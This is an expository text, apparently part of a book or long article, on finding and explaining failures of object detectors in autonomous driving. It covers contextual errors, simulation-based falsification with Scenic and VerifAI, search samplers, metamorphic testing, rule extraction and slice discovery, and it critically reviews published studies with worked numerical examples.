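Context often helps, especially when the object itself provides little information. A distant cone may be only a few pixels high, and a half-hidden one may show only its tip. In the table above, the detector finds such a cone in familiar surroundings (0.62) but not without context (0.38). Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't let the information slip away*, argue that many detectors neglect useful background information. They report state-of-the-art results on COCO with a transformer designed to use that information.

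To measure the effect of removing context, Zlotnikov and colleagues kept the objects in each photograph and replaced everything else with an artificial background. Averaged over the five detectors, missed detections rose by 13 per cent with a plain colour, 20 per cent with a smooth gradient and 32 per cent with blurry noise.

None of these backgrounds gives any information about the place, so the differences in their effects must come from how strange they look. The 13 per cent increase in misses with plain colours is probably the best estimate of the effect of losing context alone, though individual detectors ranged from a slight improvement to 43 per cent more misses. These figures are averages over objects of all sizes, and the effect may be larger for small or distant ones.

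Training a network to rely less on context can also make it worse at recognizing objects in their usual context. When Singh and colleagues gave extra weight to rare images, the network's score rose 5.9 points on objects without their usual companion but fell 5.4 points on objects with it. When they removed the images with the companion from training, the score with it fell from 66.2 to 28.7, partly because the network had far fewer images to learn from. The loss is not always large, since one of their gentler methods gained 4.3 points without the companion and lost only 0.2 with it.

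A self-driving car passes far more cones in familiar surroundings than in front of orange cars. A detector that ignored context completely might avoid the rare failures in front of orange cars but take longer to detect cones in familiar surroundings.

### Which causes fit the cones

The two accounts of the crash suggest different causes. If the network did not detect the cones, as in the preprint's account, low contrast is a natural explanation. Learned association also fits if the training images usually showed cones against road and barriers. In both cases, the car's pixels could affect the cones' scores through the receptive field.

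If the network detected the car instead of the cones, as in the published paper, low contrast alone does not explain the result. The network must also have responded to something cone-like in the car. It may have learned a shortcut based on colour, which could easily happen if cones were the only orange objects in its training images. The problem would then also be too few training examples, in this case of orange objects that are not cones.

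Recolouring the cones and the car independently would help to separate these explanations. The table uses orange and blue:

| Cones | Car | Cause: low contrast | Cause: orange cars lower the cones' scores | Cause: orange counts as evidence of a cone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orange | orange | cones missed | cones missed | car labelled "cone" |
| orange | blue | cones found | cones found | cones found |
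| blue | orange | cones found | cones missed | cones missed, car labelled "cone" |
| blue | blue | cones missed | cones found | cones missed |

A network trained only on orange cones may miss blue ones everywhere, so the experiment should include blue cones on an empty road for comparison. It should also record scores, not only detections. Let $z$ be a cone's score before $\sigma$ turns it into a confidence, with the cone's colour written first and the car's second. The quantity to calculate is

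$$I = z_{\text{orange, orange}} - z_{\text{orange, blue}} - z_{\text{blue, orange}} + z_{\text{blue, blue}}$$

If an orange car lowers the score by the same amount whatever the cone's colour, $I$ is zero. If matching colours lower the score, $I$ is negative. For example, if the score is −0.5 when the colours match and 1.0 when they differ, $I$ is −3. The orange and blue should be equally bright, or the experiment will change brightness contrast as well as colour contrast.

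Two more runs would help explain why the network misses the cones. In the first, the orange car stands beside the cones instead of behind them. This gives the cones normal contrast, so if the network still misses them, camouflage is not the cause. In the second, the orange car stands on the road without any cones. If the network outputs a box labelled "cone", it is mistaking the car for one.

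## Searching simulated scenes for failures

The recolouring experiment requires a scene in which the detector already fails. Researchers find such scenes by falsification, a search for inputs that make a system violate a stated requirement. Each input found this way is called a counterexample, and the scene with the orange car was one.

### Scene features instead of pixels

A colour image of 1,242 by 375 pixels consists of about 1.4 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images has more than three million digits, and nearly all of them look like noise. Altering the pixels of a real photograph keeps the search closer to real scenes, but it tends to find crafted adversarial inputs, which a car is unlikely to encounter by accident.

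Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, instead searched over semantic features, which are properties of the scene that people can name. In their main example, three numbers between 0 and 1 set the car's position across the road, its distance and the contrast of the image. A program turns these numbers into a picture by placing a car on a road background and shrinking it towards the point where the road's edges meet. Ten values for each number give only 1,000 pictures to check.

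The program places the car, so it can compute the car's true bounding box without anyone labeling the picture. A failure also comes with a description, such as "distant car on the left, low contrast", that an engineer can act on.

As a demonstration, they generated 1,000 pictures of a Honda Civic on a country road and ran SqueezeDet and another detector, YOLO, on them. SqueezeDet generally gave high scores and well-placed boxes, but it had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. YOLO did worse as the car got further away and had a blind spot on the far left. Because the test used only one background and one car model, it cannot show whether the detectors were affected by the car's position or by the strip of road behind it.

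This search, like the one that found the orange car, covers only the features that someone chose to vary. It also tests only the detector, so it does not show whether a blind spot would lead to a crash.

### The search loop

To find that out, researchers put the detector in a simulated car. VerifAI repeats these steps:

1. A sampler picks one scene from a family that the user has described.
2. A simulator builds the scene and renders what the car's camera would see.
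3. The driving software reacts to the images, and its actions determine what the camera sees next.
4. A monitor scores the finished run against the requirement.
5. The sampler picks the next scene, in some cases using the scores so far.

VerifAI saves the failures in a table with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature. Simulation takes most of the computing time. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) report in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* that one run can take a minute or more. Running five simulations at once let them complete 2.7 to 5 times as many runs in half an hour.

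### Describing a family of scenes

Choosing every feature of a scene independently produces unrealistic scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scenic* that 12 cars placed at random would face sideways or overlap. They therefore developed Scenic, a programming language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. The first version, in *Scenic* (2018), described still scenes, and the 2020 version added movement.

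This invented program describes scenes like the one with the cones:

```
ego = Car
broken = Car on visible road,
    facing Range(-20, 20) deg relative to roadDirection,
    with color Uniform(ORANGE, SILVER, BLUE)
Cone behind broken by Range(2, 5)
require (distance to broken) > 20
```

- The first line creates the car under test, which Scenic calls `ego`. It stands at a random point on the road and faces along it, because those are the defaults for cars.
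- The next three lines create the broken-down car. It stands on a part of the road that the first car can see, turned by up to 20 degrees from the direction of traffic, and each of the three colours is equally likely.
- The fifth line places a cone 2 to 5 metres behind the broken-down car. The position is relative to that car, so the cone moves and turns with it.
- The last line rejects any scene in which the two cars start 20 metres apart or less.

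A library for the simulator would define `Cone` and the colour names. By default, Scenic also rejects scenes in which objects overlap, leave the permitted area or can't be seen from the first car. It keeps generating scenes until one meets every condition. In Fremont and colleagues' experiments, this took at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds.

The distribution determines how often rare configurations appear. When Fremont and colleagues generated scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, their default car colours followed real-world statistics. If 1 per cent of cars are orange, 300 scenes with one broken-down car each will contain about three orange ones. The program above makes a third of the cars orange. That gives the search many more chances to find a problem, but makes the share of failures a poor estimate of the failure rate in real traffic.

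A program can also fix a condition to measure its effect. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 4,000 images from the game and tested it on scenes at noon in sunshine and at midnight in rain. Precision was 85.7 per cent in the sunny scenes and 72.8 per cent in the rainy ones, while recall hardly changed (94.3 and 92.8 per cent). Darkness and rain therefore mainly caused the detector to draw extra boxes that were wrong or badly placed, and it missed few additional cars.

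### Scoring a run

A plain pass or fail gives the search little to go on, because most runs pass. VerifAI can instead compute how far a run was from breaking the requirement. For the rule "always stay farther than $\delta$ from the obstacle", the score is

$$\rho = \min_t \,\bigl(d(t) - \delta\bigr)$$

where $d(t)$ is the distance to the obstacle at time $t$. The score is the margin at the closest moment. It is negative when the car broke the rule.

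Here are three invented runs with $\delta$ = 5 metres, which differ only in the car's speed:

| Run | Speed (m/s) | Distance at five moments (m) | Smallest distance (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30, 19, 12, 9, 13 | 9 | 4 |
| B | 12 | 30, 17, 9, 6, 10 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 14 | 30, 15, 7, 3, 8 | 3 | −2 |

Runs A and B both pass, but B comes closer to failing. If the score keeps falling by 1.5 for every extra metre per second, it will reach zero at about 12.7 metres per second. Using only the scores from A and B, a search can therefore choose to test 14 metres per second next, and it finds the failure in run C.

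Temporal logic extends this to more complicated rules. "Always" takes the lowest score over time, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. The requirement for the cones had two parts, so a run that stayed 4 metres from the cones but came within 0.3 metres of overshooting the lane would score 0.3. If the parts have different units, such as metres and seconds, the part with the lower score is not necessarily the more serious problem.

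A distance score is a poor guide to some perception failures. As long as the network finds the cones in time, the self-driving car drives the same way past a brown car as past a silver one, so the two runs score the same even if the brown car almost caused a miss. The detector's confidence might drop well before it misses the cones, which is why Dreossi and colleagues proposed using the network's output to guide their search for misclassified pictures.

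A negative score can have a cause other than the detector. Fremont and colleagues tested driving software in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and required it to stay more than 5 metres from a car running a red light. It broke this rule in about 21 per cent of 2,000 simulated runs on one map and about 17 per cent of 2,000 on another. The software had no perception component, so all these failures came from planning or control.

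### Choosing the next scene

In VerifAI, Dreossi and colleagues distinguish passive samplers, which don't use earlier results, from active ones, which do. The simplest passive method draws each feature uniformly at random. Random points clump and leave gaps, so the search can miss a small group of failing scenes for a long time.

A Halton sequence fills the space more evenly. Its values come from writing the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on in a prime base, reversing the digits of each and placing the result after the point. In base 2 this gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.75, 0.125 and 0.625, so each new value falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. Each feature has its own prime base. Base 3 gives 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9 and 7/9.

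VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler divides the range of each feature into equal intervals, called buckets, and draws more often from buckets that have produced failures. This quickly yields many counterexamples, but they tend to resemble one another. The sampler also treats features separately. If orange cars cause failures only when the cones are close, it may come to favour orange cars and short distances without representing that the failures require both.

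Bayesian optimisation uses the scores to build a statistical model that predicts the score $\mu(u)$ of any untried scene $u$, together with the uncertainty $\sigma(u)$ of that prediction. It then runs the scene with the lowest value of

$$\mu(u) - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(u)$$

where $\beta$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose one scene has a predicted score of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2, and another has 2.0 and 1.0. With $\sqrt{\beta}$ = 2, the values are 0.6 and 0, so the search tries the second scene, although the first looks more dangerous. The method suits simulations that are too slow to run thousands of times.

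Viswanadha and colleagues added a sampler that balances known failures against unexplored scenes, the multi-armed bandit. For each bucket $j$ of a feature it computes

$$Q_j = \hat{\mu}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{T_j}}$$

where $\hat{\mu}_j$ is the share of runs from the bucket that failed, $T_j$ is the number of those runs and $t$ is the number of runs so far. It draws from the bucket with the highest value. After 100 runs, a bucket with 50 runs and a failure share of 0.4 has a value of 0.83. One with 5 runs and a share of 0.2 has 1.56, so the sampler tries the less explored bucket.

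| Sampler | What it does with earlier results | Failures it tends to find |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | nothing | varied, but few if failures are rare |
| Halton | nothing | varied, with fewer gaps |
| Cross-entropy | favours buckets that produced failures | many, often similar |
| Bayesian optimisation | predicts the scores of untried scenes | often similar, more varied with a high $\beta$ |
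| Multi-armed bandit | favours buckets with failures or few runs | many, fairly varied |

Viswanadha and colleagues compared three of these samplers on seven traffic scenarios in CARLA, for 30 minutes each. The bandit sampler found more counterexamples than Halton and slightly fewer than cross-entropy, but its counterexamples were more widely spread than those from cross-entropy. The comparison did not include Bayesian optimisation, so its row in the table is based on how the method works.

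In another experiment, they sent five other vehicles towards a junction and required the car under test to stay at least 5 metres from each, with one rule per vehicle. When they counted a run as a failure only if it broke all five rules, the cross-entropy sampler found no failures. When they scored the rules separately and ranked them by importance, the bandit sampler found a run that broke all five. Because they changed both the sampler and the scoring, it is unclear how much each contributed.

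A search that finds no failures does not prove the car safe. If 1 per cent of the scenes in a family cause failures, there is a 5 per cent chance that 300 random runs will all pass. If 0.1 per cent do, the chance is 74 per cent. Random sampling lets testers calculate limits on the failure rate for the chosen family of scenes, but this simple calculation does not work for active samplers because they deliberately visit some scenes more often than others.

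### Looking only where an error would matter

Some perception errors are harmless, and some crashes happen even when the car perceives everything correctly. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia used both facts to narrow the search for failures in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017).

Their main example is a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary vehicle. Radar measures the distance up to 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and an image classifier, which reports only whether the picture contains a car. The method works as follows:

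1. Assume that the classifier is always right, and find the combinations of starting speed and distance at which the car stops in time.
2. Assume that it is always wrong, and do the same again.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe under the first assumption but not under the second. In this "region of uncertainty", the classifier decides whether the car crashes.
4. Search for pictures from that region that the real classifier gets wrong.
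5. Run the whole system with those pictures and check for a crash.

The first two steps require no pictures, so the search covers only speed (up to 40 miles per hour) and distance (up to 60 metres). The fourth step requires no driving, and only a few promising cases need the full simulation.

Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to AlexNet, an early image classifier, which tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. With a starting speed of 25 miles per hour, a distance of 40 metres and a dim picture of such a car, the system crashed and scored −24.60. It stopped in time for other candidates, such as 24 miles per hour and 35 metres, which scored 7.40.

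They also started with a crash at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres and moved the stationary vehicle to one side, where AlexNet recognised it. The score rose from −23.86 to 9.09. Speed and distance stayed the same, so this comparison, unlike the orange-car demonstration, links the crash to the classifier's error.

Another classifier, Inception-v3, missed a car 4.88 metres away. The error made no difference because the system does not use the camera at that distance. A search that scores whole runs would not detect such an error, but the same error could cause a crash in a car that relied on its camera at short range.

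The method's two assumptions are extremes, and they don't cover every error. For example, a network can detect an object but estimate its distance as 14.5 metres instead of 30. A detector that finds an object in some frames and misses it in others could also cause a crash that a detector with a constant error would avoid. The region of uncertainty might therefore leave out scenes where such errors matter.

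In a second experiment, Dreossi and colleagues dropped the two assumptions and searched the pictures directly. They trained a network to recognise cows on the road, and it classified 95 per cent of its validation images correctly. They then varied the cow's position and rotation and the amount of red in the picture, and found a cluster of errors and an isolated error. Most of the misclassified pictures led to a collision in simulation.

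### Inserting objects into photographs

Simulated scenes come with labels, but their images are synthetic. Metamorphic testing can use unlabelled photographs, because it checks whether two outputs are consistent, not whether either is correct. Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, inserted an extra object into a photograph without covering any existing one. The detector should return the same boxes as before, apart from the box for the new object.

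They cut objects out of 1,000 photographs from COCO, discarded the smallest 90 per cent of the objects, and used 500 COCO photographs as backgrounds. To keep the results fairly natural, they chose objects that resembled those already in the picture and scaled them to match. In a pilot test, placing the new object near an existing one produced 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions, so they used nearby positions in the main test. When an insertion caused an error, they moved the object towards the centre of the group to look for more errors.

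The main test covered eight detectors, four of them commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of 292,206 altered images, 38,345 (13.1 per cent) caused an error, and the rate ranged from 10.5 to 15.6 per cent across the detectors. Wang and Su checked about 800 of these images by hand and found only missed objects and false alarms, with no wrong labels or badly placed boxes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same kind of effect with their elephant, but the objects here are more plausible. Since the new object doesn't cover anything, a missed detection here nearly fits the definition of a contextual failure.

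The search concentrated on positions likely to cause errors, so the 13.1 per cent is not an error rate for ordinary photographs. Most of the backgrounds were not road scenes. The test compares the detector's output after the insertion with its output on the original photograph. It therefore counts no error when the detector misses a pedestrian both times, but does count one when the insertion makes the detector find a pedestrian it had missed.

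### Testing a complete driving system

The cars in VerifAI's demonstrations were much simpler than a robotaxi. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) tested Apollo 7.0, which the Chinese company Baidu released in December 2021. Apollo is an open-source driving system that combines camera and lidar detections before it predicts movements and plans a route. It can also use radar, but the simulator didn't support it, so the tested system had less information than a real car would.

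Their program, SimsV, starts with ten scenes that contain one obstacle each. It changes a scene by adding, removing, moving, swapping or rotating obstacles, or by changing their speed. It then runs Apollo for five seconds and compares Apollo's list of obstacles with the simulator's. If the new scene scores better than the old one on a chosen measure, SimsV keeps it for further changes.

Pham and colleagues tried two such measures: the number of obstacles that Apollo missed, and neuron coverage, which rewards scenes that activate parts of the network that the previous scene did not. They ran 300 rounds with the first and 900 with the second, 300 of them with the camera and lidar combined.

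In those 300 rounds, Apollo's median recall was 0.6, so in half of the rounds it missed at least four in ten obstacles on average. (Pham and colleagues write six in ten, which appears to be a slip.) The median share of frames in which it detected an obstacle was 0.8 for cars and 0.3 for pedestrians. In many rounds, it never detected any of the pedestrians.

Searches guided by neuron coverage placed most of the obstacles to the left of the car, while searches guided by the number of missed obstacles spread them out. Higher coverage was not associated with more misses, so it is a doubtful guide to perception failures. Every round used one of these two measures, with no unguided search for comparison, so the results don't show how much either measure helped.

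Pham and colleagues extended selected rounds to 45 seconds to see which perception errors mattered. They report 11 rounds with bad outcomes, but the cases they describe add up to 13: eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four missed destinations.

In one collision, Apollo turned left and hit a deer that it had not detected at any point in the junction. There was no collision when a pedestrian of ordinary height replaced the deer. This suggests that Apollo missed the deer because of its size or shape rather than its surroundings, so the failure was probably not contextual.

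Another collision involved a pedestrian whom Apollo detected in only 45 per cent of frames during the four seconds before the crash. When detection failed for a few frames, Apollo planned a new path that did not account for the pedestrian. Detection became reliable about half a second before impact, and Apollo braked, but too late.

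## Finding which scene features go with the failures

A long search can produce hundreds of failed scenes, too many to study one at a time. VerifAI's error table lists them by their semantic features. These four rows come from an invented table for a car detector:

| Failed scene | Car's colour | Car's model | Distance (m) | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | orange | van | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | orange | van | 8 | 14 |
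| 3 | silver | van | 6 | 11 |
| 4 | orange | saloon | 18 | 17 |

Three of the four cars are orange, but we can't tell whether colour matters without the scenes in which the detector worked. If three quarters of all the scenes had an orange car, orange cars would be no more common in the failures than in the scenes overall. The table therefore also needs rows for the successes, and a column that marks each row as a success or a failure.

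### From a table to a rule

A rule is a short list of conditions, such as "a van closer than 10 metres". Its precision is the share of matching scenes in which the detector fails, and its recall is the share of all failures that match it.

A decision tree splits the table in two at whichever condition best separates failures from successes, then splits each part again. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a part is, equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of failures in that part.

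Suppose the detector fails in 30 of 100 scenes, which gives an impurity of 0.42. It fails in 24 of the 40 scenes with a car closer than 10 metres and in 6 of the other 60. These two groups have impurities of 0.48 and 0.18, or an average of 0.30 when weighted by size. Splitting by colour, with 18 failures among 50 orange cars and 12 among 50 others, only lowers the average to 0.41, so the tree splits by distance. If it then splits the near scenes by car model, and the detector fails in 18 of the 20 with vans, the rule is "a van closer than 10 metres", with a precision of 90 per cent and a recall of 60 per cent.

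The anchors method starts from a single scene $x$ and looks for a few of its features that are enough to fix the outcome, whatever the other features are. A set of conditions $A$ is an anchor if

$$P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr) \ge \tau$$

where $f$ is the outcome (success or failure), $z$ is a random scene and $\tau$ is a threshold such as 0.9. Take scene 1 in the table. If the detector fails for 20 of the 30 vans in the data, "van" alone reaches only 67 per cent. Adding "closer than 10 metres" raises this to 90 per cent, and the search stops without using the colour or the hour.

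Unlike a tree, which has to divide up all the scenes, an anchor only has to hold for scenes like the one it started from, so it can be very precise and still match almost no scenes.

### Four scenarios in a game engine

Kim, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) applied both methods to a detector in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V, each showing one to four cars. They then wrote four scenarios in Scenic and generated 950 scenes from each to extract rules and another 950 to test them.

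The table had columns for the weather (14 types), the time of day, and each car's model (14 models), colour, heading and position. Kim and colleagues added others, such as the distance between two cars.

They counted an image as correct if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of correct boxes, $FP$ the number of wrong ones and $FN$ the number of missed cars. An image with two cars fails if the detector misses one, because the score is 2/3. With four cars, one miss gives 6/7, or 0.86, and the image still counts as correct. This may partly explain why the detector seldom failed in scenario 4, which has four cars. A false alarm can also make an image fail, so not all of these failures are missed detections.

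Kim and colleagues trained a random forest to predict from the features whether the detector would succeed. They ran anchors on the random forest because running it on the detector itself would have required a new image for every scene the method tried. An anchor could therefore also reflect a mistake in the random forest.

To check each failure rule, they added it to the Scenic program as a constraint, generated 500 new images and ran the detector on them. This table gives the best rule for each scenario:

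| Scenario | Failure rate, original program | Failure rate with the rule | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A car cuts across a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% | other car within 8.84 m, west of a given line, model "Pranger" |
| 2. One car partly hides another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% | first car closer than 11.3 m, hour 7.5 or later, any weather but "neutral" |
| 3. Three cars merge, with the sun rising ahead | 38.3% | 83.4% | "neutral" weather, hour 8 or earlier, first car's heading at most 218.08°, third car's red value at most 95 |
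| 4. A car cuts in while an oncoming car strays over the centre line | 10.4% | 57.3% | models of three cars, green and blue values of the first, red value of the third |

The rules for scenarios 1, 3 and 4 came from anchors, and the rule for scenario 2 came from a decision tree. Kim and colleagues chose each rule from four candidates by its result on the new images, which favours rules that did well by chance. But with 500 images, chance changes a rate by only about 4 points in either direction, far less than any of these increases.

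The rule for scenario 1 is surprising, since a nearby car should be easier to detect. The matching rule for success required the other car to be more than about 11 metres away, and it raised the share of images the detector got right from 65.3 to 89.4 per cent.

Comparing the rules for success and failure can also show which conditions don't help tell the two apart. In scenario 2, both rules include the same hours and weather, so neither condition separates successes from failures. The rules differ in the first car's distance, and the success rule also limits that car's model.

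Kim and colleagues also tried labelling the scenes by which units in one of the network's inner layers were active. This made most of the success rules more precise but often made the failure rules worse. In scenario 4, one such failure rule produced failures in 9.9 per cent of images, slightly fewer than the original program did.

### Rules that contain colour values

In scenario 3, the time of day has an obvious explanation, because Kim and colleagues chose a place where the rising sun would cause glare. The first car's heading also appears in the success rule, with the opposite sign, which makes it a more believable factor.

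The colour condition is harder to interpret because a red value of at most 95 fits bright blue and bright green cars as well as black ones. The label also applies to the whole image, so the detector may not have missed the third car.

Very few scenes match the rule. It allows only two of the 12 hours in the original program, one of the 14 weather types and about three eighths of the red values. Kim and colleagues state that they used only uniform distributions, so about one scene in 220 would meet these three conditions, and fewer would also meet the condition on heading. The rule therefore accounts for at most about 1 per cent of the scenario's failures.

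In scenario 4, the first car must be a "Patriot", the second a "Ninef" and the third a "Baller". The first car's green value must lie between 92.25 and 158 and its blue value must be at most 84.25, while the third car's red value must lie between 178 and 224. The first car's red value is unrestricted, so the car can be orange, with red, green and blue values of 230, 120 and 40, or green, with values of 50, 120 and 40.

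By the same calculation, only about one scene in 180,000 satisfies all six conditions. The 950 scenes used to extract the rules probably contained just one, the scene the anchor started from. The rule still raised the failure rate on new images from 10.4 to 57.3 per cent, which is impressive given how little data was behind it. But this increase is for all six conditions together, not for any one of them. The success rule for this scenario includes only the first car's model, and the Patriot is not on its list, so the model may matter more than any of the colours.

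One could test whether the colours matter by deleting the colour conditions and generating another 500 images. If the detector still failed in 57 per cent of them, the colours would be irrelevant. Kim and colleagues do not report such a test.

They report that the failure rules had very low recall on the test scenes, in some cases zero, so they generated new images to check the rules. An engineer can use such a rule to produce more failures of one kind, but it doesn't explain most of the detector's failures. They also report that the rules for scenarios 3 and 4 cover about 0.9 of the original feature space, so they must have calculated coverage as something other than a share of scenes.

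In scenario 2, the game put pedestrians close to the camera although the program had not specified any, and the detector often labelled them as cars. The game provided no data on these pedestrians, so the table had no column for them and no rule could include them. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is why anchors did worse than decision trees in this scenario.

They also fixed the camera's position and direction within each scenario, so a rule may hold only at that spot, with that road and those buildings in the background.

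### When colour stands in for the model

A rule describes a correlation, and a feature can appear in it without having any effect of its own. Suppose a detector fails in 60 per cent of scenes with a van and 10 per cent of scenes with a saloon, whatever the colour, and that most of the vans are orange:

| | Orange | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Vans | 48 failures in 80 scenes | 12 in 20 |
| Saloons | 1 in 10 | 9 in 90 |
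| All | 49 in 90 (54%) | 21 in 110 (19%) |

Suppose a detector fails on one model of van, and most of those vans are orange. If the table of scene features has a column for colour but none for model, a decision tree will produce the rule "orange car". The rule will also pass a test on new scenes if most of the vans in them are orange, but repainting the vans would not prevent the failures.

Repainting every car while leaving the rest of each scene alone reveals the mistake. With all 200 cars orange, the detector fails for 60 of the 100 vans and 10 of the 100 saloons, or 35 per cent overall. With all of them silver, it also fails in 35 per cent. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a feature that someone has set deliberately,

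$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{orange}) = 0.54 \qquad P(\text{failure} \mid \text{do(orange)}) = 0.35$$

A simulator can avoid much of this confusion by sampling colour and model independently, so that orange cars are no more likely than silver ones to be vans. A large difference in failure rate between colours would then be good evidence that colour matters. Colour can still seem to matter when it doesn't if an active sampler concentrates on scenes like its earlier failures, or if a rule is based on so few scenes that a colour appears in it by chance.

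Some features also depend on one another by construction. In scenario 1, the only condition in the success rule is that the other car's x coordinate is at least −198.1. Because the camera stood still, this meant that the car was more than 11 metres away, but the same threshold would not apply on another street.

### Changing one element of a scene

In *Causal BERT*, Resnick, Litany and colleagues (2021) changed scenes as part of their search for features linked to failures. They took 10,000 scenes from the simulator CARLA, changed one element in each, such as the weather or one vehicle's type or direction, and ran a detector on the images from before and after the change.

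Random changes can produce scenes that would rarely occur. Resnick and colleagues therefore wrote each scene as a sequence of symbols and used these sequences to train a masked language model, a network that fills in hidden items in a sequence. They then hid one element of a scene and used the model to generate a plausible replacement.

They scored each image by multiplying every box's confidence by its overlap with a true box and averaging the results. If the score changed by at least 0.2, they counted the change as important. Grouping the changes by type gave a ranking:

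| Element changed | Share of changes with a large effect | Number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| "Diamondback" bicycle | 24.4% | 123 |
| Dark, cloudy weather | 19.4% | 36 |
| "Gazelle" bicycle | 18.9% | 122 |
| Vehicle facing the camera (178.6°) | 15% | 20 |
| Tesla Cybertruck | 6.4% | 94 |
| Citroën C3 | 1.6% | 188 |

As described, the score averages over the boxes the detector returns, so a vehicle that gets no box does not lower the score. The ranking may therefore understate missed detections.

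Resnick and colleagues then built test sets with more examples of each group. The detector did badly on the bicycles and the rotated vehicles, as expected from the ranking, but it did well in dark, cloudy weather. The dark, cloudy group's high rank was based on only about seven large effects in 36 changes.

When Resnick and colleagues replaced the language model's proposals with random ones, 13.2 per cent of the changes had a large effect, compared with 10.2 per cent of those the model proposed. With random changes, a drinks lorry also ranked above the Cybertruck, although the detector did better on the lorry in the later test. The researchers attribute the difference to random changes producing scenes unlike the original data.

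A single change can alter several things in a scene. If a bicycle replaces a car, the vehicle to detect is smaller, and a vehicle behind it may also come into view. Resnick and colleagues say they narrowed down the causes but did not find the exact ones. They also left changes in position out of the ranking, because the model often moved vehicles out of the picture and every move changed the background.

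### Real photographs without prepared labels

Real photographs don't come with labels for colour, model or distance. Slice discovery searches for groups of images, or slices, that share a recognisable feature and on which a network does badly. Many methods use a pretrained network to convert each image into a list of numbers, cluster the errors that have similar numbers, and describe each cluster in words.

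For detectors, those numbers have to cover the object's surroundings as well as the object. In *VISLIX*, Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025) cropped each wrongly detected or missed object twice, once tightly and once with a region twice the size, and combined the numbers from both crops. They found that, in ordinary photographs, a car detector made errors at airports and near motorcycles.

Six engineers who work on driver assistance tried the tool. One noticed a cluster of people with horses that the program had not marked as a group. Some apparent errors were cars that the human labellers had missed. The automatic descriptions could also be misleading. In one description, the detector mistook towels and pillows for parts of a dog, but Yan and colleagues think it more likely that these objects partly covered the dog.

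*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduced AdaVision, which relies on a person throughout. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and the program retrieves matching pictures from a collection of 5 billion. The user marks a few as passes, failures or off-topic. The program then searches for pictures that fit the description and resemble the failures, while a language model suggests new descriptions to try.

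In a study with 40 users, this feedback helped them find nearly twice as many failures as a plain search did. Users who tested Google's commercial detector found that it missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow. These failures are not clearly contextual, because the snow hid part of the object itself.

Gao and colleagues tested two versions of Domino, a program that automatically groups errors and describes each group. On image classifiers, 61.6 per cent of one version's descriptions and 33.3 per cent of the other's were nonsensical or did not mention the object being classified. Even a sensible description could be wrong about the cause. One group of errors fitted "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but the classifier failed on only 10 per cent of new pictures that matched those words.

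*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), a study of how people use such tools, also found that a description can fit most images in a group even though the network doesn't do badly on every image that fits the description. Different users drew different conclusions from the same group of images.

More recent methods have language models propose the groups. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one to generate descriptions such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" and a second model to score how well each object matched them. They kept a description only if errors became more common as the match improved. They tested the method on more than 12,000 images, of which 3,769 came from the KITTI driving dataset and the rest from everyday photographs and pictures of faces.

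Of Zhang and colleagues' 102 groups, 26 per cent were false, meaning that they matched no weakness that human experts had identified. HiBug2, an earlier program that combines simple tags, returned 3,666 groups, of which 64 per cent were false. Both rates are uncertain because a language model judged the matches, and Zhang and colleagues had used the same model to propose their groups. They had also removed all errors outside the experts' list from the test data, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

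In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of pedestrians that networks do badly on in driving and railway images. They chose attributes in advance, such as a pedestrian's age and clothing colour, and used the image-and-text network CLIP to label the pedestrians. For a pedestrian detector on the BDD100k driving dataset, the worst of the top five groups had an error rate of 22 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent overall.

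They checked 60 images per label by hand. On BDD100k, 99 per cent of the "white" skin labels were right, but only 48 per cent of the "not blurry" ones. Such mistakes can invent a weak group or hide a real one. If the detector's errors are unrelated to CLIP's, the true error rate of a group is

$$e = \frac{e_1\,q_0 - e_0\,(1 - q_1)}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

where $e_1$ and $e_0$ are the error rates for objects with and without the label, and $q_1$ and $q_0$ are the shares of those labels that are right. With error rates of 20 and 10 per cent and label accuracies of 0.8 and 0.9, the corrected rate is 23 per cent. When the denominator is close to zero, the labels are too poor to use. In a separate test on portraits of celebrities, this check removed a false group, people with hats and pale skin, that had ranked first.

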